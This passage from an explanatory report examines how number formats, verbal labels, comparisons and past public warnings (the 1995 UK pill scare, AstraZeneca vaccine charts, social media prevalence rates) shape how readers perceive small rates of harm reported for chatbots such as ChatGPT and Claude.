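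| Hepatitis A on the same trip | 80 | 1 in 200, or 5 in 1,000 | 3.9 and 2.9, out of 7 |
| A child with Down syndrome | 100 | 1 in 12, or 10 in 120 | 7.5 and 6.2, out of 11 |
| A child with Down syndrome | 66 | 3 in 48, or 10 in 160 | 3.9 and 3.7, out of 7 |
| Domestic violence in Peru | 87 | 2 in 5, or 40 in 100 | 5.0 and 4.9, out of 7 |

The risk seemed larger only when one of the formats had a numerator of 1. In the last two rows, where neither did, the small differences could be due to chance. Asking people to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar did not remove the effect, but it disappeared when they saw an *icon array*, a picture with one symbol for each person and the affected ones in a different colour.

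Denominator neglect predicts the opposite result, since someone who ignored the totals would think 5 in 1,000 larger than 1 in 200. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, suggest that the difference depends on the task. Denominator neglect typically appears when people compare two ratios side by side, and the 1-in-X effect when they judge one ratio by itself. That explanation fits most of the evidence, but Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, still consider it unresolved when each bias will prevail. Researchers also don't agree on what causes the 1-in-X effect, though it may be that one unlucky person is easier to imagine than five.

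Researchers have also disagreed about how much riskier "1 in 200" seems to people than "5 in 1,000". Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, repeated the original experiment five times, and in three of those attempts the difference could have been due to chance. When they combined their results with the original ones (1,131 people in all), the effect was clearly real but smaller than first reported, at 0.42 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person who reads "1 in 200" will rate the risk higher than a person who reads "5 in 1,000" about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference.

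The effect also depends on how people answer. In the 2018 study, 975 people judged risks such as 1 in 13 or 7 in 91. The effect was clear when they answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". In the four experiments where they answered with a number, the effect always went in the same direction but was statistically significant in only one. So the format may change how a risk feels more than the number people assign to it.

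The way a risk is written can affect decisions too. The 2023 study gave people £1 and a choice between losing 5p for certain and entering a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Fewer people chose the lottery when the chance was written as "1 in 20" instead of "5 in 100". The effect persisted when the certain loss was 6p but disappeared at 7p, so the wording may matter mainly when a decision is close.

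Two experiments in the same study used numbers as small as the AI rates. In one, people were less willing to holiday in a country where 1 in 3,811 people had COVID-19 than in one where 26 in 100,000 did, which is the same rate. In the other, a charity campaign promised to cut a death rate to 0.15%. More people donated when the cut was described as "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667" than as "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". A likely reason is that 181 to 667 looks like a bigger change than 55 to 15.

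Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for the 1-in-X effect as strong, with 16 of 22 findings in favour. Anthropic's post gives its severe rates in the 1-in-X format, such as 1 in 1,300, which makes them seem larger than percentages would. OpenAI's post gives percentages, so the format alone could explain part of any difference in how alarming the two posts seem.

### Natural frequencies and what a flag means

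Natural frequencies help most with the harder task of working out what a positive test result means. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people such problems with the information as either percentages or counts of people, and far more of them reached the right answer with counts.

The classifier example from earlier shows why. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it flags 135 real cases and about 100 other users, so little more than half of the flags are right. A reader given only the percentages could easily mistake 90% for the chance that a flagged user is a real case. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader has only one division left to do.

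But a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that most people still get such problems wrong with counts, although they do better than with percentages. In some studies, counts barely help. In *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, about 14.5% of participants solved a problem about internet security, whether it used counts or percentages.

Counts may also fail to give people a feel for the size of a risk. In *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension*, participants judged two probabilities that were 50 percentage points apart. When they were given natural frequencies and answered without using numbers, their estimates differed by only 15 points on average. With icon arrays, the difference was 39 points.

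Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found a benefit from presenting a set of linked counts, all from the same group of people. This doesn't show that a single count, such as "15 of every 10,000", is easier to understand than "0.15%". A companion review by Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found mixed results on this. In one good study, people were better at finding percentages in a table than counts per 1,000. Other studies found no difference, or gave conflicting results about which format people remembered better.

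The companion review supports using the same denominator throughout. People calculate more accurately with rates when the denominators match, so they should find it easier to compare 15 in 10,000 users with 7 in 10,000 than 1 in 667 with 1 in 1,429.

Icon arrays are hard to use for such small rates. The smallest array that shows 0.15% exactly has 2,000 symbols, 3 of them coloured, and those 3 would be easy to miss on a phone.

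### Relative reductions

Formats also matter when a company reports an improvement. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* gives the example of breast screening, which news reports have credited with cutting deaths from breast cancer by 25%. In absolute terms, that is a drop from 4 deaths to 3 per 1,000 women.

Akl and colleagues combined experiments comparing relative and absolute risk reductions in a 2011 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Both health professionals and members of the public thought a benefit was larger, and found it more persuasive, when they read the relative reduction instead of the absolute one.

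OpenAI's subtitle gives the 65% to 80% reduction in relative terms, the more persuasive format. Participants in these experiments read either an absolute or a relative version of the same result, whereas OpenAI's readers have no absolute version for real traffic. The research therefore gives reason to expect them to overrate the improvement, but doesn't show by how much.

### What people understand by "rare"

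European regulators assign fixed meanings to the frequency terms for side effects in medicine leaflets. A "common" side effect affects between 1% and 10% of patients. "Uncommon" means 0.1% to 1%, "rare" means 0.01% to 0.1%, and "very rare" means less than 0.01%.

Berry, Knapp, Raynor and others have repeatedly tested whether patients understand the official words for side-effect risks to mean the numbers they stand for, and found that they don't. Ancker and colleagues count 12 high-quality findings, which together show that side effects seem more likely or more worrying when people read the official word than when they read the number. In eight of ten findings, the words also influenced what people intended to do, such as whether to take the medicine, more than the numbers did.

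On the European scale, OpenAI's 0.15% of users would be "uncommon" and its 0.07% would be "rare". Anthropic says severe cases occur "very rarely", but their rates would also be "rare" on this scale. The scale has no "extremely rare" category. It was designed for patients taking a medicine, not for a week of chatbot use, so these differences don't make either company's wording wrong, but they show how loosely people use these words.

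The drug studies suggest that someone who reads only OpenAI's description of conversations about suicidal planning as "extremely rare" might imagine a rate well above 0.15%. The words would then be less reassuring than the number. This is uncertain because the drug studies didn't test "extremely rare". The reviewers found that other words were sometimes more reassuring than numbers and sometimes less.

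Readers of OpenAI's post see the adjective and the number together, and there is less evidence on how people read that combination. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* describes an experiment in which people who read words alone overestimated the likelihood of side effects more than people who read words with numbers. The difference was greatest for the least likely side effects. This shows that adding a number to a word helps, but not what adding a word to a number does. Ancker and colleagues considered three findings on combining the two, and these were inconsistent. In one, adding a word to a 1-in-X figure made the side effect seem likelier. It is plausible that repeating "rare" beside 0.15% makes the problem seem negligible, but these experiments don't establish it.

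### When the total is already large

The experiments on denominator neglect suggest that a big count can make a risk seem large. Other research suggests that once a total is large, people hardly notice further increases. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, call this *psychophysical numbing*, by analogy with the way an extra candle is easy to notice in a dark room but hard to notice in a bright one.

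In their first study, 54 students imagined they were officials choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water that saved 4,500 Rwandan refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme separately with a road or jobs programme, and they favoured the water programme more strongly when it was for the smaller camp. When the researchers asked them directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, and 14% preferred the larger.

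In the second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purifying plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would raise the share of patients with enough water from 5% to 50% in one small camp, and from 5% to 7% in one large camp. The students rated the plane as more beneficial in the small camps, although it would save the same number of people in the large ones.

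Only the second of these findings has been replicated. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated both studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain (*Numbing or sensitization?*, 2021). Both attempts at the second study produced the original result, but all three attempts at the first produced the opposite, a preference for helping the larger camp. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including whether people judge the options separately or together. These results don't support the conclusion that large totals always make people care less.

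Denominator neglect and numbing can both occur because they concern different comparisons. Denominator neglect is most likely when people see a count and a percentage, or two counts from groups of different sizes, and pay little attention to the totals. It would make 1.2 million users seem more serious than 0.15% of users. Numbing is most likely when people judge a change against a large existing number. It would make a rise from 1.2 million to 1.8 million affected users seem less important than it is. It could also make a safeguard that helps 5,000 of the 1.2 million seem less worthwhile than one that helps 5,000 of 10,000 users at a small company.

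Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues mention an experiment on war deaths in which numbing almost disappeared when people read the number of deaths per day instead of the total for the war. A weekly count of users can't be converted to a daily count by simple division, because the same person can show signs on several days. Dividing 1.2 million by seven would give too low a daily figure.

### Stories and comparisons beside the number

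News reports often pair a rate with one person's story, and the evidence suggests that this changes how people read the number. In three of the four findings that Ancker and colleagues considered, people thought a bad outcome was more likely when they read about someone who had suffered it, even though the stated risk was the same. Stories also affected what people intended to do. If the same happens with AI, an article that describes a man's chatbot-related breakdown and then gives the 0.07% rate will leave readers with a higher estimate of the risk than the rate alone would.

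Comparisons with other risks seem to have less effect. The reviewers looked at six findings on whether a risk seems different when people also read the chance of something else, such as another cancer, and concluded that it generally doesn't. By analogy, the survey figure Platformer added on young Americans' suicidal thoughts may not make 0.15% seem any smaller, though it is still useful context.

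A company could report that 99.85% of weekly users show no explicit signs of suicidal planning, instead of reporting that 0.15% do. In four of eight comparisons, people thought a bad outcome was less likely when they read the chance of avoiding it rather than the chance of it happening. There was no effect in the other four.

### Ranges, caveats and decimal places

Companies may worry that people will trust a figure less if it comes with a range. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this with statistics on subjects such as unemployment. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a purely verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. OpenAI's warning that its estimates may change materially is verbal. If the result applies to AI figures, OpenAI could have given a range with little loss of credibility, perhaps less than its warning caused.

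The medical evidence is too limited to confirm this. Ancker and colleagues identified only five findings on uncertainty and trust, and judged them insufficient. They also reviewed 12 findings on whether giving a range makes a risk seem larger. In five, the range raised either the perceived probability or people's worry, and in the rest it made no difference. A reader who sees "between 0.5 and 2 million people" may remember mainly the 2 million.

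Small qualifying words may have little effect on how likely people think a harm is. In one experiment, people thought a side effect equally likely whether they read that it "will occur" or "may occur" in up to 1 in 10 patients. This is a single finding, and "up to" may already have suggested uncertainty in both versions. But if people overlook such words, they may also miss the "potential" in "potential suicidal planning", even when a journalist keeps it.

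In a large experiment on cancer risk, people remembered whole percentages best, and their recall worsened with each added decimal place, up to three. They also had less trust in figures with more than one decimal place. OpenAI's 0.15% has two, but rounding it to 0.2% would raise the estimate by a third, to 1.6 million people. Writing it as "15 of every 10,000" avoids decimals without rounding.

### From medicines to chatbots

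These experiments were about diseases, drugs, lotteries and refugees. Applying them to AI usage studies requires several assumptions, some of them safer than others.

The safest assumption is that people read numbers in much the same way whatever the subject. The 1-in-X effect appears with malaria, holidays and money, so it probably appears with chatbots too. It is less certain that the findings hold for very small risks. Many of the experiments used risks of 1% or more, and below that people may stop distinguishing between numbers and just think "tiny". The experiments with rates of 0.18% and 0.026% suggest that the format still matters at that level, but there are few of them.

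A bigger difference is that people in medical experiments are usually asked about a risk to themselves. Someone reading a medicine leaflet wants to know whether they will get a headache. Someone reading OpenAI's 0.15% figure is more likely to wonder how serious the problem is and whether the company is to blame, so a format that makes a headache seem more likely may not make a company seem more responsible.

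Medicine leaflets also list effects the drug may cause, while a rare-harm rate counts signs of distress whatever their cause. Experiments on side effects can't show whether reading "1.2 million" rather than "0.15%" makes people more likely to think that ChatGPT made its users suicidal. That mistake would be worse than misjudging the size of the rate.

Finally, patients usually have no reason to think that a leaflet understates a risk. Readers may suspect an AI company of playing down risks when it reports on its own product, and therefore distrust a small percentage. If so, a percentage might correct their fears less than it did in Japan.

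Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing people OpenAI's estimate as a percentage, as a count out of 10,000, as "1 in 667", as "1.2 million people", or as a percentage and a total together. They would then ask how many of every 10,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, how serious the problem is, and whether ChatGPT caused it. The answer scale would have to allow for fractions of a percent. About 90 people per format would be enough to detect a difference as large as the average 1-in-X effect, and about 400 would be enough to detect a difference half that size.

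## Past announcements of small risks: the pill, a vaccine and social media

Most of the experiments measured what people thought or intended after reading about a risk. Real announcements are harder to interpret, but people had to act on them. British officials warned women about certain contraceptive pills in 1995 and the whole country about a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. Social media companies publish the small share of views that are of harmful content, and these rates resemble the AI figures more closely than the medical examples do.

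### A doubled risk of blood clots

On 19 October 1995, the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the UK government, announced that seven brands of contraceptive pill carried about twice the risk of blood clots that other brands did. These "third-generation" pills contained one of two newer hormones. About 1.5 million women, half of all British pill users, were taking them.

The doubling started from a low level. Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament, gives the drug regulator's estimates for the older and newer pills. In a debate a week later, the MP Jeremy Bray gave the rate for women not on the pill (Hansard, 1996). The figure for pregnancy comes from a review by the EMA (2001), the EU's medicines regulator.

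| Group | Blood clots |
|---|---|
| Women not taking the pill | 5 per 100,000 a year |
| Women on older pills | 15 per 100,000 a year |
| Women on newer pills | 30 per 100,000 a year |
| Pregnant women | 60 per 100,000 pregnancies |

The relative increase was 100%, but the absolute increase was 15 cases per 100,000 women a year, or one extra clot for every 6,700 women on the newer pills.

Officials mostly talked about the doubling. Kenneth Calman, the government's Chief Medical Officer, defended the warning in a newspaper article, *Anatomy of a Pill scare* (Calman, 1995). He wrote of "twice the risk" and called the risks of all contraceptive pills small, but gave no rate. The health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that the risk was roughly half that of pregnancy (Hansard, 1995). That comparison is useful, but he didn't give a rate either.

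"Twice the risk" also left out the starting level, which was in dispute. Simon Hughes, another MP, argued that doctors had long assumed a risk of about 30 in 100,000 for every kind of pill. He said the new studies had found the older pills to be safer than expected, and a woman on a newer pill was in no more danger than the week before. Bray replied that the newer pills were still twice as risky as the older ones. A woman choosing between the two needs to know that, but she could easily have taken the announcement to mean that her own risk had just gone up.

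The advice was also confusing. Officials told women to keep taking their pills until they had seen a doctor, while the press release told doctors that most women on these brands should change to another. The government had posted letters to 190,000 doctors and pharmacists the day before the announcement. After journalists started calling at 9 am, officials moved the announcement from the afternoon to noon. Many doctors learned of the warning from the news, at about the same time as their patients. The committee sent a second letter a week later to clarify the first.

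### What women did next

Estimates of how many women stopped taking the pill depend on who was counted. Laurance (1997) reported in *Health*, for the Independent, that a study published by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suggested about one pill user in 20 had stopped. Hughes told Parliament that a family doctor in Oxfordshire had found a figure of 12% at her practice on the day of the warning. The British Pregnancy Advisory Service, which carries out abortions, said that 41% had stopped immediately, according to the Independent. If that is a share of the service's patients, as seems likely, it is far too high for pill users in general, because it leaves out women who stopped and didn't become pregnant.

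In prescription records, however, most of the change was a switch from newer pills to older ones. Use of the newer pills fell by nearly 60%, but the total volume of pill prescriptions stayed the same, according to The Pharma Letter's *Sharp fall in pill spend after UK scare* (1996). *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found that women were no more likely to be without a pill prescription six months later than in the previous year.

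These records don't rule out a wave of unplanned pregnancies. A woman who threw her pills away in October and started another brand in December could have conceived in between, and her prescriptions would look almost normal. The same study warned that women can also become pregnant if they switch pills incorrectly.

Estimates of the number of extra abortions vary widely:

- about 3,000, in an analysis that The Independent (1996) reported before the figures for early 1996 were out
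- about 10,000, along with 30,000 extra conceptions, in the ONS study
- 13,900, if one simply subtracts the 1995 total for England and Wales (163,600) from the 1996 total (177,500), both of which BBC News (1999) reported

*Health Information and Health Outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) provides the best evidence that the warning had an effect. It compares the change in conceptions around October 1995 with the change over the same months a year earlier, which removes the usual seasonal pattern. Over the five months after the warning, conceptions were about 7% higher than expected. Abortions were 9.5% higher (95% confidence interval 4% to 15%), and the rise was nearly 13% among teenagers. The same test for October 1996 and October 1997, when there was no warning, found no significant jump.

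A rise of 9.5% on the 1995 total would mean about 6,500 extra abortions if it lasted five months and 15,500 if it lasted a year. Much of the disagreement over the number may therefore be about how long the effect lasted. That is hard to establish because abortions kept rising through 1997 and 1998. Karen Dunnell of the ONS suggested that the scare had perhaps caused a lasting "crisis of confidence" in contraception, The Independent reported. Other causes could also have kept the numbers up, and the case for blaming the warning gets weaker with each year after 1995. The ONS now writes only that pill scares "correspond with" increases in conceptions.

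The warning also had benefits. A health minister estimated that it would prevent 100 to 150 clots and about two deaths a year if everyone followed the advice, according to Hansard (1995). (The regulator's rates give a higher figure of 225 clots, based on 15 extra per 100,000 among 1.5 million women. The minister didn't explain the difference.) Critics pointed out that pregnancy is riskier than any of these pills, but 30,000 extra conceptions would cause only about 18 clots at the rate in the table, so the warning may well have reduced clots overall. Its main harm was thousands of unplanned pregnancies.

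The doubling itself is disputed. The Independent reported that a High Court judge, who heard ten expert witnesses in a case against the manufacturers, found in 2002 that the newer pills probably carried no extra risk. But a later European review put pills containing levonorgestrel, an older hormone, among those with the lowest risk. The British regulator's summary, *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2014), gives the rate for these pills as 5 to 7 clots per 10,000 women a year, which is three to five times the 15 per 100,000 cited in 1995.

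Laboratory findings on relative risk make it plausible that the words "twice the risk" led to the extra abortions. But the warning was also rushed, and the advice that came with it was unclear. No comparable group of women heard "15 more cases in 100,000" instead, so nobody can separate the effect of the wording from these other factors.

Publishing the absolute rates might still not have been enough. *Official warnings on thromboembolism risk with oral contraceptives fail to inform users* tested wording that the committee later approved for pill users. Even in a group of women in higher education, fewer than 12% fully understood the absolute risks of the pill and of pregnancy.

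A scare can also do some good. French women changed their contraception after a media scare about newer pills in 2012 and 2013, and the medical journal Prescrire reports that measurable health benefits soon followed. Prescrire is not a neutral source, because it had been warning about these pills since 1996.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine charts

British regulators handled another clot risk differently in April 2021, when they had evidence that the AstraZeneca vaccine could in rare cases cause a dangerous type of blood clot. For a televised briefing, they used charts from the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at Cambridge University. The charts showed the intensive-care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks on one side and the serious harms it would cause on the other. Both were counts per 100,000 people, with a row for each age group and a separate chart for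 each level of infection.

These numbers, from The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021), are for a low level of infection, roughly that of the UK in March 2021.

| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented | Serious harms from the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
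| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

The most important result was that the vaccine's expected harms outnumbered its benefits for people in their twenties, which a single average for all adults would have hidden. Among a million people in that age group, the vaccine would prevent about 8 intensive-care admissions and cause about 11 serious clots. For people in their sixties, the benefit was 70 times the harm. The balance also depended on the level of infection. At the medium level, the vaccine would prevent 22 admissions per million people in their twenties, twice the number of clots, according to the Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021).

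The designers showed the vaccine's benefit as the number of intensive-care admissions it prevented. They explained in The BMJ's *Putting risks into context* (2021) that they thought an intensive-care admission would feel about as serious to people as the clots, which can kill or disable. The EMA later made similar charts for hospital admissions, intensive-care admissions and deaths, with advice from two members of the Winton Centre. Hospital admissions are more common than intensive-care admissions, so the same vaccine looks more beneficial on a chart that counts them. None of these measures includes the benefit to people whom a vaccinated person would otherwise have infected.

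The choice of 16 weeks also affected the comparison, because a clot caused by the vaccine happens soon after the injection, while the protection continues. If the protection lasted 32 weeks at the same low level of infection, the vaccine would prevent about 1.6 admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties, and the benefit would exceed the harm even for them.

A later version of the charts, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Weighing up the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2025), replaces "serious harms" with "specific blood clots", so readers know exactly which harms were counted. When infections fell, the Winton Centre marked the April charts on its website as no longer current.

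It is much harder to say whether the charts helped people understand the risk or affected how many got vaccinated. They were shown on national television, so there was no comparison group. The government also began offering under-30s a different vaccine where possible, which would have changed uptake of this one regardless of the charts.

Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem. Denmark suspended the vaccine in March 2021 and dropped it from its main programme in April, while Germany, France and Italy paused it for only a few days. But these countries also had different infection rates and supplies of other vaccines, which can justify different decisions, as the charts show, and would affect uptake too. Although the charts' effect on the public is unproven, they are a good model because people could use them to see whether someone of their age should have the vaccine, which is what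 they wanted to know.

### Harmful views as a share of all views

Social media companies measure rule-breaking content by how often it is viewed. YouTube publishes a *violative view rate*, the share of all video views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube takes a sample of views, sends the videos to reviewers, and calculates how many of those views were of videos that broke the rules. Facebook's owner, Meta, has a similar measure called *prevalence*, which estimates the share of all content views that go to content that breaks Meta's rules.

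According to the NZ Herald, between 0.63% and 0.72% of YouTube views in the last quarter of 2017 were of videos that broke the site's rules, and the rate had fallen by the time the company first published it three years later. YouTube declined to give the total number of these views because it thought a percentage put the problem in better context. But at a rate of 0.7%, every billion views would include 7 million views of videos that break the rules.

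YouTube gave a range, promised new figures every quarter and published earlier ones for comparison, none of which OpenAI did in its October 2025 post. Google, which owns YouTube, also paid an outside statistician to examine the method. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, Barnett (2021) called it "thoroughly sensible". He was reviewing the statistics, and a sound sample can't show whether YouTube's rules cover the videos that upset people.

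### What Instagram's users reported

Arturo Béjar made that objection to Meta's prevalence figures. He was in charge of protecting Facebook's users from 2009 to 2015 and later returned as a consultant. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), to a US Senate subcommittee, he introduced himself as the father of a girl who had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram, which Meta also owns.

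Béjar and his colleagues had helped create a survey that asked Instagram users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. The survey slides, dated 2021, became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). According to the slides, an existing Meta measure focused on experiences that broke the company's rules, whereas the new survey drew its list of problems from what users had told the company. About 238,000 people took part, according to The Record.

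The results were far higher than hundredths of a percent. Tech Newsday's *Former Meta employee alleges company ignored teen harms* reports that Béjar told Meta's executives that 51% of users had a bad or harmful experience in the past week. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2023) adds that users were 100 times as likely to report witnessing bullying as Meta's prevalence figures implied.

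Two figures have been reported for the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who received unwanted sexual advances, and they may differ because they use different denominators. Béjar first cited 24.4%, and Meta's researchers later revised the number to 13%, as Rappler reported. The revised figure is about one child in eight in a single week. Tech Newsday describes the 24.4% as a share of those who had had a bad experience. If about half of the teenagers had had one, 24.4% of that half would be about 12% of all the teenagers, close to the revised figure.

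A tiny share of views and a large share of users can both be accurate. Suppose 0.05% of views on a platform are of bullying, and that these views are spread among users by chance. The share of users who see any bullying in a week then depends on how much they look at:

| Views per user in a week | Users who see bullying at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 500 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 63% |

Even in the first row, the share of users is about 100 times the share of views. Some people see much more bullying than others, so the real share of users would be lower. But a hundredfold gap is not by itself evidence that Meta's number was wrong.

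The two measures also count different things. If a stranger sends a 14-year-old girl a compliment every day, she may find it frightening even though no single message breaks a rule. She would report it in a survey, but reviewers who saw only one of the messages would probably find no violation. The survey also has weaknesses, since people with bad experiences may be more willing to answer, and some will include things that happened more than a week ago.

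Meta's spokesman Andy Stone made a similar defence. He said that prevalence and user surveys measure different things, that the company acts on both, and that the survey didn't define unwanted advances precisely. These are fair points about the measurements, but they don't answer Béjar's main complaint. The anti-corruption site Whistleblower Network News quotes Béjar as objecting that Meta responds to reports of distress by talking about prevalence "as if that was the only relevant issue". A parent who wants to know how many children were harassed last week can't work that out from a low share of views.

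### What carries over to chatbots

The gap between views and users also exists for chatbots, as a gap between messages and users. OpenAI's 0.05% of messages is comparable to Meta's prevalence, but OpenAI also published a rate for users, which Meta's prevalence figure doesn't provide. OpenAI's classifiers, like Meta's reviewers, can find only the harms their company has defined. A survey could ask ChatGPT's users whether a conversation in the past week had left them feeling worse or led them to do something they regretted. It would miss people who don't realise that a chatbot has misled them, so OpenAI would still need to search its logs.

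The rates differ in what counts as a case. YouTube wants to remove videos that break its rules, so a lower rate is good news. A person who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan hasn't broken a rule. If OpenAI's 0.15% fell, the reason could be that fewer users were suicidal, or that suicidal users had stopped confiding in ChatGPT, possibly because they had read about companies searching their chats.

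The medical cases are less like usage studies. A pill has a fixed dose, and researchers could compare women who took the newer pills with women who took older ones or none. Even so, the three studies behind the 1995 warning were observational, and experts argued for years about whether the newer pills caused the extra clots. The AstraZeneca vaccine went through randomised trials before its release, though the clots were too rare to show up clearly until millions of people had been vaccinated. OpenAI's usage study had no comparison group and no equivalent of a fixed dose, since one user may have asked a single question that week while another may have talked to ChatGPT for six hours every night.

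Nobody can draw a Winton Centre chart for chatbots without a comparison group. The chart would have to show how many people a chatbot made worse and how many it helped, such as those who called a crisis line because it suggested one, and neither number exists. The breakdown by age and exposure would be easier to copy, because a company could publish its existing rates separately for adults and teenagers and for light and heavy users.

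The pill warning also shows that the effect of a warning depends on what people do instead. Women who gave up a slightly riskier pill without using other contraception risked pregnancy, which carries a higher risk of clots than the pill. Someone who gives up a chatbot after reading an alarming headline might talk to a friend or a doctor instead. But some of the people who told researchers about using AI in a crisis had no professional to turn to, and without the chatbot they might have nobody to talk to.

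## Recommended practice, applied to published AI figures

Most guidance on presenting small risks is for patients choosing a treatment. None of the main guides was written with chatbots in mind, but their advice on denominators, time periods and baseline rates fits the AI figures well. The guides disagree on other points, including whether a writer should try to persuade readers.

### What the main guides agree on

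*Helping patients decide* (Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2011) recommends ten ways to explain risks to cancer patients. The US Food and Drug Administration published a longer guide by its outside advisers, *Communicating Risks and Benefits*, the same year. The international standards for patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments, had their last major update in 2021. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) introduces the update's 13 articles. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, is the article on basic number formats.

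These three guides all recommend giving numbers and not just words like "rare", giving absolute risks and not just relative ones, and keeping the time period clear. The two more detailed guides also recommend using the same denominator for every risk that readers might compare.

Writers also need to state whom the risk applies to. Bonner and colleagues describe a doctor who tells a patient that an antidepressant carries a 30% to 50% chance of sexual problems. The doctor means 30% to 50% of patients, but the patient may think it means 30% to 50% of her own sexual encounters. Similarly, someone who reads that Claude may distort beliefs in "1 in 1,300 conversations" could expect it to happen in one of every 1,300 of their own conversations, when the risk depends heavily on what they talk about.

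The agreement carries less weight because the same people wrote much of the guidance. Fagerlin co-wrote the ten steps and the FDA chapter on numbers. Ellen Peters, her co-author on that chapter, also worked on the 2021 standards, as did Zikmund-Fisher. Bonner and colleagues acknowledge that they conducted an expert review, not a systematic one.

The guides differ somewhat on formats. The ten steps favour frequencies, such as 10 in 100. Bonner and colleagues accept either frequencies or percentages for a single risk, and the FDA chapter calls the evidence on the choice equivocal. Bonner and colleagues advise against the 1-in-X format because it makes risks seem larger and makes them harder to compare.

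### Whether to inform or persuade

A fourth piece of guidance concerns honesty more than format. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Michael Blastland and colleagues proposed five rules for communicating evidence. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) summarises them: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and pre-empt misinformation.

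In his chapter of the FDA guide, Noel Brewer thinks merely putting information out is too modest a goal, and communicators should aim to change what people believe or do. But he would try to change behaviour only when the best action is known. During a recall of contaminated eggs, for example, the regulator wanted people not to eat them. Men choosing a treatment after a worrying prostate test have no single best option, so they need to understand the risks and decide for themselves.

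Kerr and colleagues tested whether following the five rules makes people trust a communicator less. In April 2021, they showed unvaccinated British adults either a persuasive text about COVID-19 vaccines, adapted from the National Health Service website, or a balanced one that covered side effects and uncertainties. Average trust in the information was almost the same, at 5.3 and 5.4 out of 7. People who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more, while the most enthusiastic 14% trusted the persuasive one slightly more.

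In a second experiment, on nuclear power, people trusted the balanced text more overall. But those who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power more strongly, even though they trusted it less. So persuasion can work on people who see through it, which is a good reason not to judge a message only by whether it changes minds. (Three of the researchers had also helped to write the five rules.)

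For rare-harm rates, informing readers is a better aim than urging a particular action, because a parent, a regulator and a ChatGPT user face different decisions, and nobody knows the best action for all of them. The exception is a reader in immediate danger, whom a news story can urge to call a crisis line while still presenting the rate neutrally.

Readers' trust is also a poor test of whether a format is fair. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 763 people chose which of four vaccine messages they found most trustworthy. About 28% chose the one that gave benefits and harms in absolute terms, and 29% chose one that gave only a relative benefit and no harms. Readers may not notice what a company has left out, so the writer has to check for omissions.

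### When a comparison belittles

A comparison can help readers judge an unfamiliar number. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists an older set of decision-aid criteria that required writers to place probabilities in the context of other events. The 2021 standards only suggest considering such comparisons, because the choice of comparison can bias readers. Bonner and colleagues describe a study in which women were more inclined to choose treatment when told their breast cancer risk was above average than when told it was below average, although the risk itself was the same.

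Evidence is mixed on whether comparisons improve understanding. People with weak number skills were better at telling risks apart when they saw them on a risk ladder that included familiar risks such as smoking. But familiar comparisons did not help pregnant women tell apart very low risks of chromosomal disorders, which are closer in size to the AI rates.

Suppose OpenAI had written that 0.15% of its users show signs of suicidal planning, "compared with 1.8% of American adults who make a suicide plan". This would make the problem look far too small, because the first figure covers a week and the second a year. A comparison can also make the problem look too large. If a reporter calls the 1.2 million users "a city the size of Birmingham", readers may picture a whole city in crisis, when these users are spread among 800 million.

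A fair comparison counts the same thing, over the same period, in similar people. No published figure allows such a comparison with OpenAI's estimate, so giving the rate alone is better than adding a misleading comparison.

### How much uncertainty to include

Blastland and colleagues want communicators to disclose uncertainty and the quality of the evidence. Bonner and colleagues are more cautious, because people can find uncertainty about a number unpleasant and hard to understand, and researchers don't yet know how best to explain it.

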